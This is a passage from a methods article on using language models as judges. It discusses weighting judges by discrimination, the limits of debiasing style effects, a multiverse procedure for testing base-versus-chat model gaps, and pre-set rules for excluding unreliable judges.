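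Here s is a model's quality and γ_k is the judge's discrimination, and the method estimates both from the verdicts. In one group of eight judges, γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If two models differed in quality by 0.5, the judge with the highest γ would prefer the better model 85% of the time, and the one with the lowest would prefer it 51% of the time. A judge that chooses almost at random therefore has little influence on the ranking.

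On Chatbot Arena data for 20 models, the weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Both rankings put Vicuna-13B far above LLaMA-13B, its base model. Xu, Tan and colleagues also report that weighting improved the ranking from a mix of good and poor judges, but they measured this against a weighted ranking of the full data, which favours their method.

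The model assumes that every γ is positive and that judges' errors are independent, given the models' quality and each judge's γ. It also gives each judge a single γ for all models, so it cannot represent a judge that is generally reliable but overrates chat models. If most judges share that bias, the method will count that bias as quality and give less weight to a judge without it. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that γ is "not a measure of objective correctness".

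The assumptions are even more restrictive for a single matched pair, because every γ is positive and so all judges must favour the same model apart from chance. If five judges clearly prefer the chat model and two clearly prefer the base model, the method will probably treat those two as hardly discriminating between the models. The method therefore cannot test for a reversal between judges, though it may be useful for ranking many models.

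A related method models a known bias, such as a preference for long or well-formatted answers, as a separate term and subtracts it. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone cannot separate this bias from quality if each answer has its own quality score and a fixed style. If a judge rates a formatted answer two units above a plain one, the data fit equally well whether the difference is due entirely to quality or entirely to formatting. Using 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The effect of answer order can be estimated from comparisons because the same two answers appear in both orders.

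Their first remedy is to check the correction against a few trusted labels. With ten or more labels, the check never passed a bad correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, although they say the error rate could be as high as 6%. The other remedy is to show the judge the same content in two styles. For a base–chat comparison, that means rewriting each model's answers in the other's style and judging both versions.

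### A test for a base–chat gap

These results suggest a procedure for testing whether a particular gap depends on how it was judged:

1. Generate both models' answers once, save them, and use the same answers throughout.
2. Before looking at any results, write down a small set of evaluation setups that a reasonable researcher might have used. Include at least two judges from different providers, and fix the rules for ties, empty answers and unusable verdicts.
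3. Run every setup at least twice, with pairwise comparisons in both orders.
4. Have people label a random sample of answers from each model, or a random sample of pairs, without knowing which model wrote which answer or what the judges decided.
5. Report the sign and size of G for every setup, its range across setups, and an interval for each value. Give the corrected gap and the judge's error rates for each model alongside them.

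With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, each setup takes 3,220 judge calls, because the judge either compares 805 pairs in two orders or scores 1,610 single answers, and every call is run twice. Eight setups take 25,760 calls.

Repetition matters because the same judge gives some different verdicts when it is run again. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, but the default judge's disagreement with itself between two runs accounted for about half of that. The total score moved by only 0.18 points.

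The second and fifth steps come from multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in psychology in 2016. Researchers often have to make arbitrary choices when they prepare their data, such as which participants to exclude. A multiverse analysis repeats the calculation for every reasonable combination of these choices and reports all the results. Yorke cites this work as a model for testing judge setups.

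A multiverse analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of judge and prompt, but the share of setups that favour the chat model is not the probability that the chat model is better. The researcher picked the setups, and they all grade the same answers. Adding five similar prompts for a judge that favours chat models would raise the share without adding much evidence. Because the setups share answers, each resample used to compute the intervals should draw whole questions, together with both models' answers and every verdict on them.

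To show a reversal, the two estimates must also have opposite signs and intervals that exclude zero. If one setup gives G = +2 and another gives −1, each with an interval of ±4 points, the sensible conclusion is that neither setup separates the models. Gaps of +9 and −7 with the same intervals would be a reversal. If every setup gives a gap between +5 and +20, the direction holds, but a claim about the size should give the whole range.

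Correcting the gaps for judge error can then show whether the judges made different errors or measured different things. If all the setups are meant to reproduce the same human verdict, their corrected gaps should roughly agree. But Qwen and Llama Guard, which labelled Olmo 3's answers, used different definitions of a harmful answer, so there is no single true gap that both should match. Correcting their gaps would require human labels under each definition, and the report should give the two gaps separately.

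### Leaving out poor judges

One objection to reporting the full range is that a bad enough judge can make any result look uncertain. Gemma-2B, whose trivia verdicts barely agreed with people's, should not be given as much weight as GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers are right to exclude such a judge, but they are also tempted to exclude any judge whose verdicts contradict their conclusions.

The safest way to avoid this is to set the rule before seeing any gap and to base it only on error rates. A researcher might require J to be at least 0.5 for both the base and the chat answers, measured on labels not used in the final correction. If the same labels are used for both, the judges that pass will tend to be those whose error rates look better on that sample than they really are. Researchers can first run simple controls, as Thakur and colleagues did, by having the judge grade answers that copy the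 reference and answers that only repeat the question. Agreement with other judges is a poor criterion because judges can share errors.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, a minimum J of 0.5 would have excluded both judges. In mathematics it would have kept Gemma 4 31B, whose J values were 0.64 and 0.67, even though its verdicts gave Qwen a false lead of 3.8 points. Results from judges that meet the minimum therefore still need correction, especially when the gap is narrow. Correction is also a less drastic alternative to exclusion, since a method such as PPI++ gives an uninformative judge almost no weight.

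When researchers change their plans after seeing the first results, disclosure is the best available protection. Han and Kim dropped their planned sixth judge and changed their rule for majority votes, and they reported both changes and what they had already seen. They also repeated their main analysis without GPT-6 Luna, the judge that agreed least with the voters. The median correlation with the human ranking rose to 0.78, which was still below what they had predicted, so their conclusion did not depend on including Luna.
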